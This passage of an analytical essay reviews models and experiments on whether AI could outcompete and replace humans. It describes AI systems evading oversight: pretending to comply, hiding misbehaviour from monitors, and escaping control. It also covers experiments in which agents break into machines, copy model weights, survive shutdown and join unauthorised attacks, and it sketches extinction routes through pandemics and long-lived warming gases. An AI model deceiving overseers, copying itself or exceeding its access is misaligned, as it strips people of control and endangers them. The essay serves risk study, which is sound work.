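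The formula is a theorem, but nobody knows which values to use in it. There is no record of a failure that wiped out every instance of a lineage without people restoring it. The result also depends on the length of a generation. A failure rate of 0.5 per cent every three months is about 2 per cent a year, so if helping takes a tenth of earnings in either case, the favoured share is 5 per cent for a three-month generation and about 20 per cent for a one-year generation.

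### Mistakes and self-repair

People will sometimes restore the wrong systems. Targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that people restore an aligned instance, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they make no mistakes, and at s = 0.5 they don't distinguish between the two at all. AI systems may also be able to recover from failures without human help, which is called autonomous restoration. If a is this ability as a fraction of what people can restore, the favoured share becomes

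f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. Both mistakes and self-repair protect instances that have done nothing for people, so both make helping less worthwhile. The table gives the favoured share for p = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | No autonomous restoration | 10% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
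| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears and people lose their influence on AI's behaviour once its capacity to repair itself reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to repair it. When AI lineages depend entirely on people for repair, people still have to target with more than 85.5 per cent accuracy before selection favours any help.

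These figures assume that the instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't. If they all act alike in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risks, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same costs and failure rate, it favours full alignment only if targeting is at least 99.4 per cent accurate. Even with perfect targeting, autonomous restoration must stay below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity. Copies that share weights may well act alike, so the less strict figures in the table could be too optimistic.

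The results are much better if people also reward helpful systems in normal times, for instance with money, data or hardware. Selection favours full alignment whenever the extra rewards an aligned instance can expect, compared with a self-directed one, at least cover the cost of helping. If helping costs 10 per cent of earnings and people target rewards with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. The reward has to exceed the cost because some rewards go to self-directed instances by mistake. Smaller rewards also help. With perfect targeting, a 5 per cent reward halves the net cost of helping and raises the favoured share from 20 to 40 per cent.

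This supports Cowen's idea of paying AI systems by results. Large enough rewards, unlike rescue after a failure, work even when failures are rare and AI can repair itself. But people would have to keep paying these rewards in every generation. That would get harder if AI came to control most of the economy, because people might have little to offer that AI systems couldn't get for themselves.

### How the incentive can disappear

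A lineage can spend its resources on learning to repair itself instead of on helping people. Suppose that giving up 1 per cent of its earnings to help people gets 10 per cent of its instances restored after a failure. If the lineage could restore 11 per cent itself for the same money, selection would shift all of that spending to self-repair. Because the switch is abrupt, gradual progress in repair technology could have no effect on behaviour for a long time and then eliminate alignment altogether.

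Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any technical progress. If a fixed number of technicians looks after twice as many instances, each instance can expect half as much help. Suppose autonomous restoration starts at 5 per cent of human capacity. Once the AI population has grown a little more than fourfold, human help per instance has fallen enough to raise that ratio to 20.4 per cent, the level at which alignment vanishes in the example. Alignment eventually disappears for good if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures will sometimes reduce its numbers and alignment can return.

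Whether this dilution happens depends on the kind of repair. Replacing burnt-out machines takes more work when there are more machines, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of repair in this part of their analysis and the second when they study how the two populations affect each other.

People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the better behaviour it produces, including those who don't check. In the running example, suppose some people target their help perfectly and the rest restore systems at random. At least 71 per cent of people must target their help before selection favours any alignment. If fewer do, their checking achieves nothing. Even when enough people check, the practice can last only if they get enough of the benefit themselves.

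In the model, checking is an inherited trait, so natural selection gradually removes the people who check. This is a poor description of how societies inspect things. People rarely test their own drinking water, but they pay taxes for someone else to do it, and a government could fund AI inspectors in the same way. The free-rider problem would then become the political question of whether voters and companies are willing to pay for inspections.

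### Enough help for humans to survive

Selection may favour some help for people without favouring enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly:

human growth = g + E(f × b − (1 − f) × d)

Here g is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, f is the aligned share, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. If exposure can rise without limit, humans survive in the long run only if the aligned share is above

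f(req) = d/(b + d)

If exposure has a ceiling, the required share is somewhat lower, because ordinary human growth can make up for part of the harm.

If a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, half of all AI activity has to be aligned. The 20 per cent in the running example is enough only if the good is more than four times that harm. A lineage gains nothing from meeting this requirement. It helps people only as much as its own growth justifies, which may be less than they need.

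This makes the conditions for survival stricter than those for some alignment. If aligned activity does nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm, for example, the required share of aligned activity is only 10 per cent.

| Condition in the running example | For some alignment | For human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy, with no autonomous restoration | Above 85.5% | Above 91.5% |
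| Autonomous restoration, with perfect targeting | Below 20.4% of human capacity | Below 10.2% of human capacity |

If targeting is 88 per cent accurate, AI lineages go on helping people, but people can still go into decline. Someone living through this could point to many real benefits of AI and wrongly conclude that the relationship was working.

Lo and Zhao prove that the human population in the model falls toward zero with probability 1 if the aligned share stays below the required level and AI can outgrow humans without human help. Under these conditions, the number of AI instances per person keeps rising, and so does the harm, until the human population starts to shrink. Dilution and free riding can each produce this outcome by eliminating alignment.

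AI lineages that can't repair themselves don't eliminate humans in this way. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer AI instances after each failure, so the AI population also shrinks and does less harm, which lets the human population recover. In one simulation, both populations rise, collapse and rise again. This protection is weak because the theorem puts no limit on how far the human population can fall. The theorem also treats population as a continuous quantity, so it allows humans to recover from a fraction of one person, whereas a severe enough collapse of a real population would be permanent.

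All of this depends on the assumption that self-directed AI activity harms people. Without that harm, humans would need no help to survive alongside any number of AI instances. The model assumes the harm rather than deriving it from a cause such as competition for land or energy, so it can't support the conflict premise of the displacement argument. It also assumes that the human population would grow indefinitely without AI, although many countries' populations are already shrinking. Finally, it measures success by human numbers, so a future in which a large human population had lost all its influence would still count as a success.

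### A race between two growing populations

When a larger human population can repair more AI systems, helping people becomes more valuable as their population grows, and the extra help lets it grow further. If the population shrinks, helping people can become less valuable, and the loss of help can shrink it further. If AI can also sustain itself, the outcome may depend on which population grows faster at the start.

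Lo and Zhao simulate this with a failure probability of 10 per cent, a cost of helping of 20 per cent and targeting accuracy of 98 per cent. Humans need an aligned share of 32 per cent to survive. At the start, selection favours a smaller share because there are too few people to be much use to AI. The favoured share reaches 32 per cent once human repair capacity is about six times AI's own.

In one run, five shared failures during the first human generation hold the AI population back. Humans pass the threshold in their fourth generation, and both populations then keep growing. Another run starts from the same position but has only one failure in that generation. The AI population grows so quickly that the human population starts to decline before it reaches the threshold, human capacity to repair AI falls, and alignment disappears. In 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of failures, humans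 pass the threshold within ten generations, before their population declines.

The 52 per cent depends on parameters that nobody has measured, so it isn't an estimate of humanity's chances. In the simulations, the same starting conditions can lead to opposite outcomes because of a few early accidents. Slowing AI down early has a lasting benefit in the model, since it gives humans time to become worth helping.

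To test how much the results depend on their choices, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random parameter combinations and checked how often selection favoured enough alignment for humans to survive. They assumed that AI had no autonomous restoration and that exposure to AI could rise without limit.

| Parameters | Combinations with enough alignment |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Lower required share | 5.5% |
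| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| More frequent failures | 11.9% |
| Cheaper help | 20.1% |
| All four of these changes | 99.7% |
| Baseline with a 5% reward | 10.7% |
| Baseline with a 20% reward | 36.4% |

These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't probabilities either. Comparing the rows is more informative. No single change makes coexistence likely, but a 20 per cent reward has a bigger effect than any of the others. Autonomous restoration makes matters much worse. When it reaches a tenth of human capacity, selection favours no alignment at all in 95 per cent of the baseline combinations.

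### Harsh penalties and evasion

Besides rescuing and rewarding AI systems, people decide which ones to run and can refuse to copy those that misbehave. Evolution can therefore also act on a system's ability to avoid that decision. In a simplified version of the model without failures or rewards, a system judged self-directed loses a fraction of its copies, and the evaluation is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Some lineages stay self-directed, some genuinely comply, some only appear to comply, and some escape human control. Compliance reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretence by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent. The table shows each type's growth relative to an unpunished self-directed system.

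| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretends to comply | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Genuine compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty leaves misbehaviour advantageous. A harsher one puts compliant systems at a disadvantage because the evaluation sometimes punishes them by mistake, while in the model those that pretend or escape never get caught. At a 90 per cent penalty, a compliant system loses 9 per cent of its copies to mistaken punishment, on top of what it loses by complying, and pretence becomes the better strategy.

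The range of penalties that favour compliance depends heavily on the evaluation's error rate. If the evaluation is wrong 5 per cent of the time, any penalty above 11 per cent favours compliance. At an error rate of 20 per cent, only penalties between 16 and 28 per cent do, and at 30 per cent none does. In this example, improving the evaluation would be more useful than increasing the penalty. But if pretending became easier than complying, no penalty would favour compliance. That could happen if, as Müller and colleagues expect, cleverer systems are better at deception.

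Some evidence of a similar effect comes from training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning led them, under strong pressure, to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. This happened within a training process, not through competition between lineages, so it supports the mechanism but is little help in judging which penalties would be too harsh for a whole population.

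*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so designs form a branching tree in which a lineage can't return to an earlier design. Harris defines a system's fitness as the resources it receives for its descendants.

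Fitness doesn't have to increase in this model. A lineage could design worse and worse successors, and if it were the only lineage, nothing would stop the decline. The systems with the highest immediate fitness don't always win either. Long-run growth also depends on their descendants' fitness, so a system that leaves many poor successors can lose to one that leaves a few good ones.

Harris proves that two further conditions are enough to bring almost the whole population close to the highest fitness it can reach. The first is that fitness has a finite limit. The second is that every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy, which only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve what the lineage has achieved, even if later designs fail.

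He then supposes that people reward both usefulness and successful deception, and that the two vary independently. Under the same conditions, evolution maximises both, so people would get very capable AI that was also as deceptive as possible. If a system can gain up to 10 points for usefulness and up to 3 for deceiving its evaluators, the population approaches 13 points. An honest system with 10 points for usefulness loses to a deceptive one with 9, whose 3 points for deception bring its total to 12.

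Harris suggests handing out resources according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though AI systems could still learn to exploit the tests. His result also depends on deception always being advantageous, whereas Boudry expects developers to catch and correct it. The model can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't allow people or AI systems to change their strategies in response to each other.

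A third model does allow evaluators to improve. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), combining better evaluators with tests that changed over time stopped deceptive traits from taking over without a large loss of fitness, which no single measure achieved. This fits the penalty example, in which the quality of the evaluation matters more than the severity of the punishment. Here too, the AI systems were only simulated.

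### When control ends

Training and penalties may produce a helpful AI population, but in Lo and Zhao's model it stays helpful only if people keep rewarding or restoring helpful systems. Suppose that helping reduces a lineage's replication by 5 per cent per AI generation, that people no longer distinguish between helpful and unhelpful systems, and that there are 50 AI generations in each human one. Within one human generation, a fully aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed rival then falls to about 8 per cent of what it was.

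The change can be much slower when people still favour helpful systems to some extent. In three simulated cases, selection eventually reduced the aligned share to 20, 38 and 48 per cent, but the average during the first human generation after control ended was at least 87 per cent in each case. It typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the final shares, which is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

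People could therefore watch AI behave well for decades and learn little about where it was heading. The delay is also a problem for the model's main results about coexistence, which assume that AI lineages adjust immediately. By the model's own estimate, adjustment may take centuries, and what lineages give up by helping and AI's ability to repair itself are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Lineages that redesign themselves might adjust much faster, but the model includes only selection among existing types.

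To keep control, people also have to be able to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that this independence reduces people's reproduction by 30 per cent, and that only independent people have children in a generation when AI fails badly. If one AI generation in 500 has such a failure, and there are again 50 AI generations in each human one, selection favours a population in which about 32 per cent of people are independent. But in their example, more than 40 per cent must be independent for people to punish self-directed systems effectively. If failures are five times as common, selection favours full independence.

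The assumption that everyone who depends on AI dies childless after a failure is extreme, but the general point is more plausible and doesn't require natural selection. People tend to stop practising skills they rarely need, so very reliable AI may leave them less able to control it than AI that occasionally breaks down.

### Mutual benefit and governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats coexistence as a form of mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other. People supply AI with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI helps people with memory, prediction and physical work. The paper's simulations track human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict. In them, well-being and AI development support each other, governance limits conflict, and conflict grows when the relationship becomes one-sided.

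Chakraborty ran the simulation from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Coexistence resulted in 52.5 per cent of them and AI domination in 40.5 per cent, while the remaining 7 per cent got stuck in a state with little benefit for either side. The outcome depended mostly on how developed AI was at the start. The 52 per cent in the race between humans and AI is similar only by coincidence, because it is a share of random sequences of failures rather than of starting points on a grid. Both figures would change with different parameters.

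In these simulations, too much governance can be as bad as too little, at least by Chakraborty's measure of coexistence.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

But the coexistence index counts AI development as part of success, so holding AI back lowers the score even if people keep their position. The domination index is more relevant to the displacement argument, and it is zero under excessive governance. People lose many of the benefits of AI, but AI does not take over. Harsh penalties in Lo and Zhao's model are more dangerous, because they can fill the population with systems that evade human control.

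Chakraborty also proves that the relationship settles into a single stable state if the forces that restrain growth and conflict are stronger than the mutual benefits. This result offers limited reassurance because the proof assumes that society always moves in whatever direction raises an overall coexistence score, which is much of what needs to be shown. Chakraborty also uses "coexistence equilibrium" for any resting point of the system, so people may not do well in a stable state.

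The model also leaves out competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. Plants and the bees that pollinate them have a stable partnership in many places, but some bees bite through the side of a flower and take the nectar without touching the pollen. If plants can't favour the bees that pollinate them, the others get the same food for less work. A stable partnership between humans and AI could break down in the same way if AI systems that gave nothing back spread faster than cooperative ones.

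## Could AI systems keep themselves going without people?

As AI systems need people less, being needed protects people less, as in Lo and Zhao's coevolution model. An AI would have to do several things to keep itself going without people, and present systems are much better at some than at others.

| Task | What AI systems have done | What nobody has seen them do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy themselves to another computer | Succeeded in laboratory tests on weakly protected machines | Spread through well-defended real networks |
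| Get computing time and money | Rented servers and made payments in simulations | Pay their own way for months |
| Survive attempts to remove them | Passed parts of simplified tests | Keep running while people hunted them |
| Repair their software | Fixed programs and set up models on unfamiliar hardware | Look after themselves for years |
| Maintain chips, power and factories | Helped people with parts of the work | Run the whole supply chain |

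### Copying a model to another computer

A running AI system consists mainly of a model's weights and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. To replicate, the system has to copy both to a new place, start them there and check that the copy works.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, claimed that two AI systems could already copy themselves. They let the systems, downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba, type commands on a computer and told each to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's model succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Meta's in five.

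The task was much easier than the title suggests. Each system started in a folder containing its own code and weights, on a computer powerful enough to run two copies, and nothing was set up to stop it. But the models had to plan a long series of steps, sometimes more than 30, and they sometimes failed to predict the effects of their actions. In one failed attempt, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the server running its own model.

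The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills involved separately. Its *RepliBench*, released in 2025, covers four: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing time, and staying in place without coming back under human control. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. A model can meet that standard by succeeding in only about 7 per cent of individual attempts. That may be enough for an AI that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure would be detected.

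Scores have since risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent on 11 of the 20 groups, while two models exceeded 60 per cent on those same groups by the summer of 2025. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, with one try at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

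In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan's group objected that tests of separate skills can miss a system's ability to do the whole job. But the group's own systems already had access to the computer they were copying themselves to. Air, Volkov and colleagues removed this advantage in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). On a closed test network, an agent had to break into another computer and install a working model there, with no human help after the first instruction.

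| Model | Released | Model it had to copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Itself | 33% |

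These rates exclude refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 cases. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own computers, so the Claude and GPT models had to install one of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models instead of copies of themselves. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at spreading another company's model.

Starting in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next computer. The researchers then ended the experiment.

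The researchers had given each target a single, fairly easy weakness and no defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself for now because it needs so much computing power.

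A self-copying AI spreads only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 19 per cent, each copy would have to attack more than five equally weak computers. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 6 per cent on the third computer in a chain, and at that rate each copy would have to attack about 17. If people usually caught each copy after three or four attacks, the AI would die out at either rate.

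*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. However, those studies covered models only up to mid-2025, before the largest gains by Claude and GPT models in the table.

### Staying in place

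Pan and colleagues also tested whether a system could survive being shut down. They added code that responded to a shutdown signal by telling the system to copy itself first. It did, and the copy kept running after the original stopped. But a person had supplied the instruction, and both copies were on the same computer, so unplugging it would have stopped both.

An escaped AI would last longer on machines that nobody watches. On 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves to cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the researchers ran a model across 15 television boxes and that it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.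 The boxes cost about $55 each, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

In a separate test, a downloadable model called GLM-5.2 completed the copying process on all eight simulated devices in four of five runs. None of the devices required a login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too big for them. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. He is right about this test, since anyone could have stopped the spread by switching off the server. The Anthropic researchers roughly estimate that a model small enough for such devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, provided small models keep improving at their past rate.

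An AI would run slowly even on a very large network of household devices. Criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices in a single network, but the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) estimates that together they have only about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. A large AI data centre has hundreds of thousands of these chips. The network would, however, be hard to shut down because it has no centre.

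AI systems that copy themselves might adapt by passing on what they learn. In a simulation, each copy passed on notes about what had and hadn't worked, and a small model's success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to 84 per cent in later ones. This is the kind of inherited learning that Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian, so it doesn't need blind selection.

People wouldn't have to find every device themselves, because internet providers could cut off infected customers. When providers did this to customers infected by Mirai, an earlier hijacking program, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody told the customers. Unlike Mirai, an AI might study the defence and change its approach.

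### Money, computing time and motive

A model that needs two data-centre chips, each renting for $2.50 an hour, would have to earn nearly $44,000 a year to keep running, and as much again for each copy. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at faking the identity documents that banks ask for, so they would probably have needed human helpers to open an account. AISI expected better image generators to change this.

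Stealing computing power would be cheaper than renting it. Live Science reports that an agent linked to Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. It runs AI models on the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. Such a virus needs no rented computers, but it loses its computing power whenever the owners clean their machines.

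An AI able to do all this would also have to try to replicate. In 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a group of computers. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a related case from August 2026. Three copies of Claude with conflicting instructions for the same piece of software released self-copying malware against one another. They did this only to finish a task, and they were not spreading their own weights.

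### Agents that reached outside systems

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into systems their developers hadn't meant them to reach. In the spring, according to Futurism, Anthropic reported that a preview version of Mythos had escaped a closed test environment, gained access to the internet and messaged a researcher's phone. Air and colleagues note that the model did not copy its weights.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three outside organisations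 during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. A harmful program from one of these models had run on 15 systems.

The agents in these incidents could act together and get past some real defences, but they still ran on their developers' computers, so the developers could stop them. However, the developers were slow to realise that they needed to stop them. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended.

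An AI might therefore do better by staying where it is. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about risks to humanity, describes a May 2026 report in which METR studied how four leading companies use unreleased models. METR concluded that the models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small unauthorised operations inside the companies. Such an operation wouldn't need to earn money or find computers, but it would depend completely on people, because the company would unknowingly be paying for its electricity and replacing its broken chips.

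### Software repair and falling behind

An AI running without people would have to fix its own software when it broke. Anthropic researchers found that a small model could set up the programs needed to run an AI on eight of nine kinds of hardware. AISI tested models on software tasks that take a person at least an hour. The best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023, but more than 40 per cent of the time by mid-2025.

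These tests last hours, but an independent AI would have to run for years without a fatal mistake. If an AI makes one risky repair a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, it has about a 69 per cent chance of surviving a year but less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten. Having many copies would help, because a working copy can restart a broken one, but it would help much less if all the copies made the same mistake.

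An escaped AI would also improve more slowly, because it would keep the weights it left with. It could take notes and rewrite its harness, but training a much better successor requires a large data centre. Developers would meanwhile keep improving their own models. If the leading models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, an AI that escaped today would be three doublings behind after a year, and people could use the newer models to hunt it. An AI that left its developer would therefore lose much of the speed that the displacement argument depends on.

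### Chips, electricity and buildings

Hardware wears out even if nobody attacks it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of them, and people had to do significant work only three times. But restarting a job on other chips doesn't repair the broken ones. If 9 per cent of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about seven years.

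The electricity would probably fail long before that. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the average use of 800,000 American homes. People deliver the fuel for much of this power, balance the grid and repair the lines after storms. Solar panels and batteries could keep a smaller data centre going for longer, until their parts failed.

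Making new chips is harder still. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, each with more than 100,000 parts. Even though TSMC already knew how to build chip factories, the one it announced in Arizona in May 2020 didn't begin mass production until late 2024.

Some of the knowledge AI systems would need isn't written down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong would be gone. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects AI systems to learn these jobs before they have to do them alone, since companies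 could make money by automating them. She also thinks more intelligent systems could work out the missing details by trial and error.

AI Impacts concludes from this dependence that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would also kill itself. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* replies that an AI wouldn't have to build its own supply chain from scratch, because it could use human factories and laboratories until it had built something better. The two claims are compatible. Dependence gives an AI a strong reason to wait, but it protects people permanently only if the AI can't become independent in the meantime.

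### Robots and the disagreement over dates

Cotra and Lee call AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep increasing its numbers after every human had died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within twenty and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

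Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most repeat a narrow task in a fixed place. Companies also make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and that robots use too much energy and break down too often.

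Reliability matters because robots would have to maintain one another. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours before it wears out, but replacing it takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, including mining the materials, making the parts and assembling them. The robot population would shrink, however clever the robots are. If each robot works for 20,000 hours instead, replacing it takes only a tenth of its working life, and the rest can go into building power stations and chips.

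Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching other robots spread slowly. Six years ago, he saw small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they were about to appear everywhere. They worked well but still aren't everywhere, perhaps because repairs cost too much compared with the price of delivering lunch. Waymo has a working driverless taxi but still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. These examples are good reasons to expect a long delay between a prototype and mass use. However, Waymo and the delivery robot company had to persuade customers and regulators, and an AI that had taken control might not need to.

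The two forecasts differ less about what happens once production is growing steadily. If companies make 10,000 useful humanoids this year and double production annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after fourteen. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra thinks this growth may already have started, while Lee thinks it can't start until the robots are much better.

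Cotra also thinks AI systems could sustain themselves without humanoid robots. Systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory work and design tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee accepts that intelligent enough systems might manage something like this but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so there is no production trend to extrapolate.

### Needing fewer people

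People could lose much of their protection even if AI never becomes fully independent of them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AI systems running, counting everyone needed in the mines, power stations and factories. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If 30 million people are necessary today and automation removes 99 per cent of their work, 300,000 could keep the same number of AI systems running.

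These people wouldn't need to know much about chips. Cotra imagines workers with cameras and earpieces who do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He also doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential metal, somebody has to be there when a machine jams.

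An AI that needs a thousand workers could pay them, threaten them or find volunteers, but one that needs tens of millions needs something close to a functioning human economy. Cotra therefore wants researchers to estimate how many people the current AI population depends on and track how quickly that number falls.

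## Would being outcompeted by AI mean extinction?

An AI that no longer needed people could still leave them alive. Humans don't depend on mountain gorillas, yet more than a thousand survive in central Africa, mostly because people protect them. Whether humans would survive being outcompeted depends on how it happens. AI systems might kill them, outbid them for the resources they need to live, or take over their decisions.

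| Route | What it requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate killing | An AI that aims at extinction, has the means and can manage without people | Extinction, or scattered survivors |
| Crowding out | AI that wants the same land and energy, and people too poor to pay for them | Decline, possibly to zero |
| Loss of influence | People hand over work and decisions until nobody needs their cooperation | Survival without influence, at least at first |

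### Killing everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer (2025) describes a study he led on whether AI could kill every human. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team examined only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

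The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that launching all of them would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. The warheads couldn't hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Diseases are more dangerous. One that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But if a second, equally deadly disease infected all the survivors, only about 80 would be left. The main obstacle for the AI would be reaching everyone, because communities would isolate themselves. If the diseases reached 99.9 per cent of humanity, about 8 million people would never catch either one, however deadly they were. The AI would have to find these people and kill them in some other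 way.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't drive humans extinct, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team found that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Being spread out wouldn't protect people, because everyone shares the same atmosphere.

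Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems involved, got people to help while hiding its plans, and could keep running after society collapsed. Current AI systems lack the last ability because they rely on people for electricity and chips.

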